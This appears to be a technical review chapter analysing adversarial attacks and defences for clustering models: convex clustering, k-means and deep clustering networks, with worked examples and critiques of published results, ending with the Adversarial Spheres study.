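Suppose the cluster means are distinct, all within-cluster weights are positive, and every denominator in γmin is positive. Then the model returns exactly this partition if γmin ≤ γ < γmax.

The proof first replaces each cluster with its mean. The other clusters can shift the mean of cluster α by at most γW_α/n_α, so no two means can coincide while γ is below γmax. The rest of the proof shows that when γ is at least γmin, the attraction within each cluster is strong enough to keep its members together.

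With unit weights, every μᵢⱼ is zero, and γmin is the largest ratio of a cluster's diameter to its number of points. The denominator of γmax becomes 2n − n_α − n_β. For the four points, γmin = 4/2 = 2 and γmax = 11/4 = 2.75, so γ = 2.5 lies between the bounds.

Sun and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to check these conditions before finding the right clusters. This matters less for an attack, because the partition to preserve is the one the model already found on the clean data. Zheng and Li use that partition to recompute γmin and γmax from the perturbed data. If γ still lies between them, the attack has failed.

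The test can certify safety but cannot prove vulnerability. For example, the formula guarantees only for γ ≥ 6/3 = 2 that the points −4, 0 and 2 will share a cluster, but with unit weights they already do so at γ = 5/3.

### Moving one point

An attacker who moves only the third of the four points, with γ held at 2.5, gets these results:

| Third point | Centroids, in the original order | Clusters |
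|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6, 6, 12.5, 11.5 | {0, 2}, {14}, {20} |
| 19 | 6, 6, 11.5, 11.5 | {0, 2}, {14, 19} |
| 10 (clean) | 6, 6, 7, 7 | {0, 2}, {10, 14} |
| 9 | 6, 6, 6.5, 6.5 | {0, 2}, {9, 14} |
| 8.75 | 6, 6, 6.25, 6.5 | {0, 2}, {8.75}, {14} |
| 8.5 | 6, 6, 6, 6.5 | {0, 2, 8.5}, {14} |
| −4 | 1.83, 1.83, 1.83, 6.5 | {−4, 0, 2}, {14} |

The partition does not change while the third point is anywhere from 9 to 19, because the right pair stays in one cluster as long as its points are no more than 2γ = 5 apart. At −4, the third point is in the left pair's cluster instead. The bounds for the old partition are then γmin = 9 and γmax = 1, so no γ satisfies both.

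Zheng and Li give a wider safe interval, from 8.8 to 22.67. Within it, γmin is below γmax, so some value of γ would preserve the partition, but that may not be the value in use. With the third point at 22, γ would have to be at least 4 and below 4.25. At such a γ the clean data already form a single cluster, so there would be no partition for the attacker to disrupt.

The same oversight affects their corollary that if the partition changes, either the condition on the weights or the inequality γmin < γmax must have failed. With the third point at 20, both hold (γmin = 3 and γmax = 4), yet the partition changes at γ = 2.5. The corollary needs to allow for γ falling outside the interval. The theorem already requires γ to lie in the interval, so it is unaffected.

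### Smooth centroids, abrupt clusters

The centroids in the table change continuously. As the third point moves from 9 to 8.5, it leaves one cluster and joins another, but its centroid slides from 6.5 to 6.

This smoothness holds for any data if the weights are fixed. The solution is then a *proximal operator* of the data, meaning that it minimises half the squared distance to the data plus a fixed convex function. Such an operator never stretches distances:

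‖Y*(X) − Y*(X′)‖ ≤ ‖X − X′‖

This makes the solution 1-Lipschitz, a property that Chi and Steinerberger (2018) cite in *Recovering Trees with Convex Clustering* as a reason to prefer the method. *Provable Convex Co-clustering of Tensors* (2018) proves it for an extension to data with several kinds of rows and columns. The property follows from the convexity of the attraction term. At the minimum, X − Y* is a subgradient (a generalised slope) of that term at Y*. Subgradients of a convex function are monotone, which here means that the inner product of (X − Y*) − (X′ − Y*′) with Y* − Y*′ is at least zero. Rearranging this gives ‖Y* − Y*′‖² ≤ ‖X − X′‖ ‖Y* − Y*′‖, and the inequality follows. In the table, moving the third point from 10 to 9 shifts two centroids by 0.5 each, a total distance of about 0.71.

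Zheng and Li describe robustness with a weaker property called *calmness*. The solutions are calm at the clean data if there is a fixed constant L such that, for any small enough perturbation ε, every solution near the original one lies within L‖ε‖ of some clean solution. A solution that moved by √‖ε‖ would not meet this condition, because a perturbation of size 0.0001 would shift it by 0.01, a hundred times as far, and the ratio would grow without limit as the perturbation shrank.

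Convex clustering with fixed weights is calm with L = 1 for every dataset and every γ, so calmness cannot distinguish datasets that are easy to attack from those that are hard to attack. The bounds γmin and γmax make this distinction, and the theorem about them does not use calmness. An attack exploits the step from centroids to clusters, which Chi, Allen and Baraniuk (2014) call "an inherently discrete operation" in *Convex Biclustering*.

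In practice, the weights usually depend on the data too. A common rule gives a pair the weight exp(−φ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²) if one point is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and zero otherwise. Chi and colleagues proved for their related model that the solution is jointly continuous in the data, γ and the weights. But moving a point slightly can change which points are nearest neighbours and so make a weight jump from zero to a positive number, and the 1-Lipschitz guarantee no longer applies.

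Rosen and Xu (2026), in *Affinity Graph Connectivity in Convex Clustering*, note that if positive weights do not connect all the points, the clustering problem splits into a separate problem for each connected part. An attacker might therefore cut a few links between neighbours instead of moving centroids apart. The recovery theorem offers little protection against this because it requires a positive weight between every two members of a cluster, and nearest-neighbour weights often leave some of these at zero.

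### The attack as a bilevel problem

To choose the best perturbation, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another. The inner problem is the victim's clustering of the perturbed data X(ε), and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of ε. Zheng and Li state this *bilevel* problem in two ways, where U(ε) measures how much the clustering has changed:

- maximise U(ε) subject to ‖ε‖ ≤ a
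- minimise ‖ε‖ subject to U(ε) ≥ δ₀

The attack has two versions. In one, the attacker does as much damage as possible with a perturbation ε of limited size. In the other, the attacker looks for the smallest ε that does a required amount of damage. In both, the centroids Y*(ε) must minimise the clustering objective on the perturbed data X(ε). Test-time attacks on support vector machines take the same two forms, except that the model stays fixed while the attacker searches.

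The four-point problem can be solved by hand. At γ = 2.5, convex clustering keeps the original partition exactly when the points in each pair are at most 5 apart and the means of the pairs are more than 10 apart. On the clean data, the points in the right pair are 4 apart and the means are 11 apart.

If the attacker may move all the points, the smallest attack that splits the right pair pushes 10 and 14 away from each other by just over 0.5 each, which has an ℓ2 norm of just over 0.71. A larger budget achieves nothing more until it reaches 1, when the attacker can do more damage by moving every point 0.5 towards the middle. The means are then 10 apart, and all four points merge into one cluster. The best attack has therefore changed from pushing 10 and 14 apart to moving both left.

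Larger problems need a numerical search, which the thresholds make difficult. A finite dataset has only finitely many partitions, so any U that depends only on the partition changes only in jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based solver usually has no direction to follow.

### Measuring the damage

Zheng and Li's main choice of U is the *δ-measure*, which Battista Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2013. It counts the pairs of points that were in the same cluster before the attack and are in different clusters after it, or the reverse. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. In the four-point example, splitting the right-hand pair gives δ = 2, and merging all four points into one cluster gives δ = 8.

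Suppose there are two clusters and the attack moves s of the n points from one to the other. Each moved point changes its relation to all n − s points that stayed put, while the moved points remain together. The measure is therefore

δ = 2s(n − s)

δ rises with s only until s reaches half the number of data points. Zheng and Li give an example with five points in clusters of four and one. Moving one point out of the large cluster gives δ = 8, and moving two or three gives δ = 12. They conclude that δ does not fully represent the deviation.

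The tie looks right, however, because cluster labels are arbitrary. Moving three of the four points turns {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} into {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5}. After swapping the cluster names, only two points, 1 and 5, have changed clusters, the same number as in the previous case. The count of moved points exaggerates the change, and δ corrects it.

For K clusters in which only the first loses points, sending s_ℓ of them to cluster ℓ and S in total, Zheng and Li derive

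δ = S(2n₁ − S) + Σ s_ℓ(2n_ℓ − s_ℓ), summed over ℓ = 2, …, K

With clusters of nine, one and one, δ is 56 when two points move from the large cluster to each small one, 66 when three move to each and 64 when four do. δ also depends on how the departing points are divided between the small clusters. If seven points leave, δ is 62 when they split two and five, and 66 when they split three and four. With three equal clusters and an even split of the departing points, δ always rises with the number moved.

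The conditions that Zheng and Li place on U are harder to defend. They require that U(0) = 0, that U(ε) > 0 for every nonzero ε, and that U never decreases as ‖ε‖ grows. The second condition contradicts their own robustness theorem, which shows that some nonzero perturbations leave the partition unchanged, so any measure based on the partition must be zero for those perturbations.

The monotonicity condition fails too, because the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Moving the third point from 10 up to 18 leaves the clusters unchanged, while the smaller move down to 8.5 regroups the data. Zheng and Li's theorems show when δ rises with the number of moved points, not when it rises with ‖ε‖. A better condition would require U to be zero exactly when the partition is unchanged.

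### Tests on flowers, seeds and wine

The first experiment uses Fisher's Iris data, a standard set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Zheng and Li cluster 100 of the flowers by one feature, petal width, with γ = 500. They add the same ε to the petal widths of only the first five flowers. No label changes when ε is between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six labels change and δ jumps to 1128, which matches the formula's prediction of 2 × 6 × 94.

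The units are puzzling. R Documentation's *Edgar Anderson's Iris Data* gives the measurements in centimetres, and petal widths in the full dataset run from 0.1 to 2.5. The interval in which nothing changes would be 5.45 cm wide, more than twice that range. The first five flowers in the standard list all have petals 0.2 cm wide, so an ε of 1.1 would move them to the middle of another species' range without changing any label.

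Millimetres fit better, because Zheng and Li state that their perturbations stay within roughly 30% of each feature's range, and their Iris budget of 7 is 29% of 24 mm. An ε of 4.30 would move the five petals from 2 mm to 6.3 mm, just past the 6 mm of the widest petal in their species. The flower with that widest petal could be the sixth to change label.

With a = 7, the largest deviation is δ = 4974, at ε = −6.45. The smallest perturbation in magnitude that reaches a target of δ₀ = 1200 is −5.65. If the five flowers are the first five in the standard list, both attacks give them negative petal widths, whichever unit is right. Lowering the target from 1200 to 1128 would reduce the size of the necessary perturbation from 5.65 to 4.30 or less.

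The experiment does not check the theorem quantitatively. Zheng and Li do not compute γmin and γmax for the flowers or report the weights. The weights cannot all have been 1, because γ = 500 would then merge all 100 flowers into one cluster.

They then compare two ways of solving the budgeted attack. A grid search tries evenly spaced values of ε, while MATLAB's general-purpose solver fmincon follows gradients estimated from small differences in U. They add two more datasets for this comparison, again with one feature each.

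| Data | Method | ε | δ | Changed labels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (100 points) | grid search | −6.45 | 4974 | 52 | 12.90 |
| Iris | fmincon | −7.97 | 4470 | 40 | 2.20 |
| Seeds (140 points) | grid search | 0.95 | 5750 | 25 | 16.49 |
| Seeds | fmincon | 1.985 | 4752 | 75 | 4.82 |
| Wine (178 points) | grid search | −0.154 | 7422 | 115 | 13.51 |
| Wine | fmincon | 0.0387 | 7316 | 116 | 4.56 |

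Grid search found a larger deviation than fmincon every time but took about three to six times as long. Zheng and Li explain that fmincon returns a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A staircase has zero gradient at almost every point, so it is not surprising that the solver stopped short of the maximum. Grid search works here because ε is a single number. Trying 100 values for each of ten independent perturbations would take 100¹⁰ clustering runs.

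The number of changed labels also tracks δ poorly on Seeds, where the attack that changed 25 labels has a higher δ than the one that changed 75. If the data had still formed two clusters, 75 changes would have given a δ of 2 × 75 × 65 = 9750 instead of 4752. The fmincon attack must have changed the number of clusters, unless the table contains an error.

Zheng and Li also consider two standard ways to compare clusterings. The *Rand index* (RI) is the share of pairs of points on which two clusterings agree about whether the points belong together. They report that RI falls as |ε| grows and recommend 1 − RI as a deviation function. But by their definitions, δ = n(n − 1)(1 − RI), so 1 − RI is a rescaled δ and cannot be monotone where δ is not. On the Iris data, the table implies that RI rises from 0.498 at ε = −6.45 to 0.548 at ε = −7.97.

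*Normalised mutual information* measures how much information one clustering gives about the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zheng and Li reject it as a simple deviation function because on the Iris data it falls, drops to zero and then jumps back up. The same objection applies, less strongly, to δ and the Rand index.

### A defence against extreme points

Statisticians have studied a defence for corrupted data, though Zheng and Li do not test one. In *Robust convex clustering*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2019) generated 50 points in two clusters and replaced a fifth of the features in 6% of the points with values between 10 and 20. Ordinary convex clustering then gave one outlier its own cluster and put all the other points together, so its adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, fell from 1 to 0.

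This failure happens because the spring's pull on a centroid grows with the distance to its point, while the attraction of the other centroids stays constant. A point that is far enough away therefore always pulls its centroid away from the others. Liu and colleagues replace the squared distance with the Huber loss, which is quadratic up to a distance τ and linear beyond it, so the pull in any one feature is at most τ. With this change and weights less sensitive to outliers, the index stayed at 1 even with 10% of the points corrupted. With 6% corrupted, the new weights alone raised the index only to 0.13 with 20 features and 0.37 with 50.

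With τ = 7, the clean solution in the four-point example is still [6, 6, 7, 7]. The third point can now move right by any distance without changing the partition, because the centroid of the right pair stops at 11. But moving it to −4 is still a successful attack, which merges all four points into one cluster. The Huber loss limits the influence of extreme values, but that does not by itself protect the boundary between clusters.

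Liu and colleagues also prove that, for small enough τ, an attacker must corrupt about half the points to push the centroids arbitrarily far. But with unit weights, this guarantee applies only where two separate clusters cannot exist. With d features, it requires τ√d to be less than about γn/2. Two clusters can stay apart only if τ√d is at least γ times the size of the larger one, which has at least n/2 points, because the force tying each centroid to its data point must resist the pull of the whole opposite cluster. The simulations are better evidence for the defence, though their outliers were random and a deliberate attacker might do more damage. The defence also loses strong convexity, so a unique solution is no longer guaranteed in general.

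### From clusters to networks

Convex clustering shows that a training-data attack can exist even when the solution moves smoothly. However, no experiment has yet compared this proxy with a deep network, so its predictions about direction, size and remedies remain untested there. All of Zheng and Li's data also have a single feature.

There are also reasons to expect deep networks to behave differently. The attacker here alters the same points that the model then clusters, but someone who poisons a network usually wants it to make errors on new inputs. The nearest equivalent in clustering is damage to points the attacker left alone. On the Iris data at ε = −6.45, the attacker moved five points and 52 labels changed, so at least 47 of the changed labels belonged to points that had not moved. But convex clustering fits a separate centroid to every point, while a network applies the same weights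 to every input, so damage could spread very differently.

The model is also simpler and more stable than most. *On Convex Clustering Solutions* (2021) proves that the unweighted version can learn only convex clusters, so it cannot identify a crescent wrapped around another group. Its stability is unusual even among clustering methods. Chi and Steinerberger note that a little random noise can drastically change the tree produced by standard hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. A proxy chosen for its stable solution may well make other learners look safer than they are.

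The bilevel form is the part most likely to apply to deep networks, since it requires only that the victim trains on data the attacker can change. Zheng and Li suggest putting a deep network in the inner problem. Thresholds could also apply, because a network turns continuous scores into discrete labels too, and a poisoned example may have no visible effect until a score crosses zero.

However, the smooth movement of the solution depends on convexity. The objective (y² − 1)² + εy, for example, has two valleys. Its lowest point is near y = −1 when ε is slightly positive and near y = 1 when ε is slightly negative. An arbitrarily small change in the data can therefore move the best solution by about 2, though a training run that started in the left valley might stay there.

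For a network, then, the perturbation alone does not determine Y*(ε) or the damage U(ε). The same poisoned dataset might do great harm with one random seed and little with another. An attacker would have to choose whether to target the average damage, the worst case or the damage in one particular run. A defender would lose the certificate that γmin and γmax provide, because it applies to the one solution that convex clustering is guaranteed to reach.

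## From k-means to deep clustering networks

Researchers have attacked both k-means, which is far more common than convex clustering, and the deep networks that now cluster images. This makes it possible to compare a simple clustering model with its deep counterparts.

### Nearest centroids

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters k, and the algorithm starts with k centroids. It assigns every point to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats until no point changes cluster.

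A point x lies on the boundary between two clusters when ‖x − c₁‖² = ‖x − c₂‖². The ‖x‖² terms cancel, which leaves

2(c₂ − c₁)·x = ‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²

K-means with two clusters separates points with a flat boundary halfway between the centroids and perpendicular to the line joining them. If the centroids stay fixed, it is therefore a linear classifier with weights c₂ − c₁, and the SVM formula gives the smallest change that moves a new point into the other cluster. If the attacker changes the data before clustering, the centroids move too.

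### Bridges between clusters

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) set out a general framework for attacks on clustering. They were concerned that security companies cluster malware collected from the open internet, so an attacker can easily add samples to the data. They noted that clustering has no test phase in which a finished model labels new inputs, so the attacker has to change the data being clustered.

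Researchers tried two attacks on single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest. One, a poisoning attack, adds a few points to spoil the clustering of everyone else's data. Because single linkage measures the distance between clusters only by their closest pair of points, one point placed between two clusters can join them.

On 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, the number of clusters rose from 3 to 100, the maximum allowed, when the added images made up only 0.2% of the data. The algorithm set the number of clusters itself, and it had to divide the data very finely to separate the digits that the bridges had joined. Images with random pixels did no harm, because each one ended up in a cluster of its own.

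The second attack, obfuscation, hides the attacker's own points in an existing cluster. Biggio and colleagues shifted 100 images of the digit 3 towards the 6s. When each change was limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3 to 4, the altered images joined the cluster of 6s while still looking like 3s. With a larger limit, some of them separated again because the images that had connected them to the 6s had moved too close to the 6s to bridge the gap.

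Biggio and colleagues guessed that methods based on averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better. They also warned that k-means depends so much on its starting centroids that its response to a perturbation is almost impossible to predict.

### One altered point, several changed clusters

In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) altered a single point so that other, unaltered points changed cluster. They call this *spill-over*.

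If k-means settles on the clusters {0, 0, 6, 6} and {9, 10}, the centroids are 3 and 9.5, and the boundary is at 6.25. The attacker then moves one of the points at 6 to 9.5. The right centroid stays at 9.5, but the left one falls to 2 and the boundary falls to 5.75. The other point at 6 is now to the right of the boundary, so it changes cluster.

The proof for k-means generalises this example:

1. Choose a point x in the first cluster on the side facing the second, so that (x − c₁)·(c₂ − c₁) ≥ 0.
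2. Move x to c₂. This leaves the second centroid unchanged, and x is not an outlier because it sits at the centre of a cluster.
3. The first cluster, which had n₁ points, has lost x. Its centroid retreats by s = (x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1).
4. A point y on the same side of c₁ as x now belongs to the second cluster if ‖y − c₂‖² − ‖y − c₁‖² was no more than ‖s‖² + 2(y − c₁)·s.

In the example, s = 1. The left side of the last condition is 12.25 − 9 = 3.25 and the right side is 1 + 6 = 7, so the point switches.

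The theorem assumes linearly separable clusters and establishes only that spill-over points may exist. If no points lie near the boundary, none spill over. The effect also shrinks as clusters grow, since removing one point from a cluster of 200 shifts the centroid by only 1/199 of that point's distance from it. Finally, the proof moves x all the way to the centre of another cluster, which is inconspicuous but not a small perturbation.

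The six points also have another stable solution, {0, 0} and {6, 6, 9, 10}, with a total squared distance of 12.75 instead of 36.5. Different starting centroids could have put both 6s in the right-hand cluster without any attack. An experiment on k-means therefore has to separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of new starting centroids.

Chhabra and colleagues chose the point nearest to the other cluster's centroid and searched for the change to its features that most altered the clustering, as measured by δ. They limited the change so that the point would not look like an outlier. The attacker must have the data and be able to see how the algorithm clusters altered data, but does not need to know which algorithm is in use.

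| Data | Method | Size of attacked cluster | Points that switched, including the altered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat seeds | k-means | 79 | 2 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 209 | 5 |
| Small digit images, 4s and 1s | Ward | 181 | 24 |
| Small digit images, 9s and 8s | Ward | 164 | 21 |
| MNIST digits, 4s and 1s | Ward | 192 | 11 |
| MNIST digits, 3s and 2s | Ward | 176 | 2 |

Chhabra and colleagues got their most striking results with Ward's method, which builds clusters by merging smaller ones and which their theorem does not cover. In their two tests on k-means, altering one point caused only one other point to change clusters in one test and four in the other.

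They also argue that spill-over survives when the attacker knows only a noisy version of the distance measure. A point can switch clusters only if a certain quantity is negative, but their proof shows just that this quantity is greater than some negative number. This bound allows spill-over but does not guarantee it.

### Attacks on deep clustering networks

A deep clustering network learns, without labels, to map an image to k probabilities, one for each cluster. After training, its weights stay fixed while it assigns new images to clusters, so it has a test phase, which ordinary clustering lacks.

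Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attacked six deep clustering networks. They trained a generator network to perturb images so that the target network's output probabilities move as far as possible from their original values. To keep the altered images realistic, they limited the size of the perturbation and trained the generator against another network that learns to tell altered images from real ones. The attacker needs the dataset and the target's output probabilities, but not the target's weights.

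The table shows accuracy before and after the attack. Accuracy is the share of images in the right cluster once the clusters are matched to the true classes. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each have ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 79% → 10% | 43% → 7% | 85% → 12% |
| MiCE | 83% → 44% | 44% → 20% | 62% → 43% |
| NNM | 84% → 41% | 48% → 15% | 81% → 25% |
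| SCAN | 82% → 48% | 51% → 14% | 79% → 22% |
| SPICE | 92% → 36% | 54% → 15% | 94% → 16% |
| RUC | 90% → 33% | 53% → 26% | 87% → 30% |

The networks put most of the altered images into a few clusters. SPICE, for example, put most of the STL-10 images in its cat cluster. This resembles how universal perturbations produce dominant labels, although here each image gets its own perturbation.

The generator needed at least 2,150 batches of 256 images, or about 550,000 queries, to learn its task. Chhabra and colleagues call this number minimal, but a service that limits queries could make the training difficult. An attacker could get round such a limit by transferring perturbations computed on another model. Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person, returns only cluster labels, so Chhabra and colleagues computed perturbations on a CC network that they had trained on the same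 set of faces. These perturbations reduced the normalised mutual information between the service's clusters and the true identities from about 0.97 to 0.62.

Neither of the defences they tried worked well. RUC, an add-on they applied to SCAN, trains on perturbed images. With RUC, it took larger perturbations to lower the scores, but the scores still fell a long way. SSD, a detector of unusual images, caught on average 12% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100.

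### Shared vulnerability, different mechanisms

The 2022 attack on deep networks works differently from the k-means attack, so its results don't show that the k-means attack carries over. In the k-means attack, spill-over moves a centroid and misplaces points that the attacker left alone. The attack on deep networks leaves the model unchanged and misplaces only the images that the attacker altered. Chhabra and colleagues explain that the earlier attacks cannot be used on a network whose weights are frozen. The equivalent attack on k-means would freeze the centroids and push a new point across the boundary, which is always possible and needs no theorem about spill-over.

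A closer comparison would be an attack that poisons a deep clustering network's training data. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to 5–20% of the training images. The trained network clusters ordinary images almost normally but misplaces images that carry a trigger. The trigger barely affects a network trained on clean data. That network's accuracy on ten ImageNet classes fell only from 89.5% to 89.0% when images carried the trigger.

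Zhou and colleagues trace the attack to the training objective. Contrastive clustering randomly alters each image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, to make two versions, and trains the network to represent both in the same way. A trigger that survives in both versions is easy to match, so the network learns it. Another part of the objective rewards consistent cluster assignments, which ties the trigger to particular clusters. k-means has no such objective. Spill-over is meant to change the cluster assignments of clean images, whereas this attack is meant to leave them unchanged.

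Their defence retrains the poisoned network to imitate a clean one on clean images, but it removes only part of the effect. It also assumes that the defender already has a clean network for the same task, which they could use instead.

Some systems combine the two kinds of model. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm then groups the lists. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, argues that these systems are harder to defend than those that compare an image with a stored template the attacker cannot alter, because in clustering the attacker can alter both of the images being compared. Adversarial training is also awkward because there is no fixed label to train towards. In Ke's experiments, defences adapted from classifiers gave poor protection, and a group of networks trained on different parts of the data did much better.

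### Perturbations from a network, tested on k-means

If k-means and deep networks had the same weakness, perturbations might transfer between them. In *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means*, Omari, Kim and Montague (2024) tested transfer from a deep network to k-means. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits, applied them to images, and used k-means to classify the perturbed images. They used 856 clusters and gave each cluster the label of the majority of its images.

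Accuracy was about 92% on clean digits and 43% on perturbed ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures the network had never seen, accuracy was 79% on clean images and 38% on perturbed ones. Omari and colleagues call this a surprising example of attack transfer.

However, the perturbation budget was ε = 1, which allows any pixel to take any value if the normalised pixels run from 0 to 1. There was also no comparison with random noise of the same size, so the perturbations may have been large enough to spoil the images for any classifier. The success on clothing also suggests this, since a network trained only on digits has little information about what separates a shirt from a coat. The experiments did not transfer any perturbations from k-means to the network.

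Omari and colleagues then adapted adversarial training to k-means. They perturbed half the training images, raised ε in 40 steps, and started each step from the previous step's centroids. Accuracy under attack rose from 43% to 80% on digits and from 38% to 74% on clothing, while clean accuracy fell by only one or two points. But the perturbations in training and testing came from the same unchanged network. With 856 centroids, k-means could have placed some among the perturbed images and fitted that network's patterns. An attacker who computed new perturbations from the final centroids might reduce accuracy much more.

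Other defences come with proofs. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) considers data with n features in which an attacker may change every feature of every point by up to δ (here the size of the change, not the measure of damage). Its version of k-means recovers well-separated clusters if δ is well below 1/κ, whereas standard methods need δ to be well below 1/√n. Here κ is the greatest length of a perturbation with entries of at most 1 after projection onto the space spanned by the cluster means. It ranges from 1 to √n, so the gain depends on the data. In a related calculation on CIFAR-10 images, a subspace that kept over 99% of the signal had a κ of about 20, compared with a maximum of 32. Awasthi and colleagues report that later work used the same idea to make deep networks more robust at test time.

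*Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (Malik, Kargin and Hassibi, 2026) chooses centroids for the worst data distribution within a fixed distance of the observed one. The solution replaces all-or-nothing cluster membership with smooth weights. In experiments, the method improved outlier detection and robustness to noise, though a deliberate attacker would be a harder test.

### A softmax classifier as a nearest-centroid rule

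The most direct link between k-means and deep classifiers is mathematical. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, start from the last step of an ordinary classifier. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), its *representation*. The last layer has a weight vector W_k for each class, and the network picks the class with the largest score f(x)·W_k. (The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.) The proof is short:

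1. Add the same vector v to every W_k. Every score changes by f(x)·v, so the winning class stays the same.
2. Choose v so that the new vectors Z_k = W_k + v all have the same length.
3. Expand the squared distance: ‖f(x) − Z_k‖² = ‖f(x)‖² − 2f(x)·Z_k + ‖Z_k‖². Only the middle term differs between classes.
4. The class with the largest score is therefore the class with the nearest Z_k.

For example, suppose the representation is a single number and the weights for two classes are 3 and 1. Adding v = −2 to each weight gives the centroids 1 and −1. An image with f(x) = 0.5 scores 1.5 for the first class and 0.5 for the second, so it is assigned to the first class, whose centroid is also closer to 0.5.

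Hess and colleagues require only that the representation's dimension be at least the number of classes minus one. Step 2 needs slightly more, because no v works if three different weight vectors lie on a straight line. Trained weight vectors are unlikely to line up that exactly.

The paper's title overstates the result, however. k-means assigns points to centroids and moves each centroid to the mean of its points, but the proof covers only the assignment. The Z_k come from the weights and may lie far from every image's representation. The result also holds for a linear classifier with no hidden layers, so it cannot by itself explain anything specific to deep networks.

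It does make the geometry of the last layer exact. Suppose two centroids are a distance D apart and an image's representation is a distance r from its own centroid. The boundary between them is then at least D/2 − r away. If the earlier layers never stretch a distance by more than a factor L, an attacker has to change the pixels by an ℓ2 distance of at least

(D/2 − r) / L

This slightly simplifies a bound that Hess and colleagues prove. With D = 10, r = 1 and L = 100, the image is safe from changes smaller than 0.04. If L is 10,000, the guarantee shrinks to 0.0004, even though the last layer is unchanged. Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and estimates can be far too high.

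The formula suggests making r small as a defence. Hess and colleagues retrained networks to place each image's representation close to the mean for its class, and they measured confidence by distance from that mean. For each of 500 CIFAR-10 images, they then searched for a single pixel whose change would fool the network. Retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 44–52% to 13–18% for one type of network and from 33–34% to 5–7% for another, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. The retrained networks also lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM on MNIST. Hess and colleagues did not try PGD, a stronger attack that might fool the retrained networks more often.

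### The four tests

k-means passes the existence test, as nearly any model would. Its more distinctive prediction is that altering a few training points will move untouched ones. To test that on a deep clustering network, an experimenter would have to alter a few training images, retrain from the same random seed and count how many clean images changed cluster.

The nearest-centroid rule gives the exact direction of an attack within the last layer of a softmax classifier, but the earlier layers determine which change to the pixels produces movement in that direction. Perturbations transferred well between most of the six deep clustering networks but poorly between SPICE and CC, even though both clustered the same images. The direction of a successful attack therefore seems to depend on what each network has learned as well as on where the classes lie in pixel space.

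No experiment has tested a prediction about size. The spill-over formula applies to one altered point in a cluster of known size, and the last-layer bound depends on L, which is hard to calculate.

The best result for k-means is a defense that moves representations closer to their class centroids, which made networks harder to fool by changing one pixel. But that defense came from the geometry of nearest centroids, not from the spill-over attack.

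## Two concentric spheres

The linear and clustering proxies simplify the model. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues instead simplified the data and trained real networks on it.

### A task with a known answer

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 centered at the origin and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center, spread evenly in all directions. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier only has to compare the point's distance from the origin with a threshold such as 1.15.

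Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of rectified linear units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so its true label cannot change. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

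It is surprising that a network with no errors in 20 million trials has errors only 0.18 away from a typical point, though less so given that the gap between the spheres is only 0.3. The effect also depends on the number of dimensions. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

### A boundary in the shape of an ellipsoid

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler *quadratic network*, which has one hidden layer, squares the input to each hidden unit and adds up the results. After a rotation of the axes, its decision boundary is

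α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The network's decision boundary is the ellipsoid Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, centred on the origin. On the first axis, the inner-sphere point has z₁ = 1, so the sum is α₁, which must be at most 1. The outer-sphere point has z₁ = 1.3, so the sum is 1.69α₁, which must be at least 1. The same limits apply on every axis, so the network classifies every point correctly exactly when all the coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1.

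When the network was trained on fresh points at every step, it learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a fixed set of one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper gives two versions of this result, one with 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and the other with 394 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

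A network can be this accurate with wrong coefficients because a typical point's squared length is spread over all 500 axes, which makes the sum close to the average coefficient. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1. All of them are wrong, but their average is 0.8, well inside the permitted range. The network misclassifies an inner-sphere point only if more than five sixths of its squared length lies along the second half of the axes. A random point has about half its squared length there, and the chance that it has more than five sixths is around 10⁻³³. An attacker can push a typical point past that threshold by moving it just 0.36 along the sphere.

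Gilmer and colleagues estimate error rates with a normal approximation, which would give 10⁻¹⁸ in this example, so their estimates are best read as meaning that errors are too rare to find by sampling.

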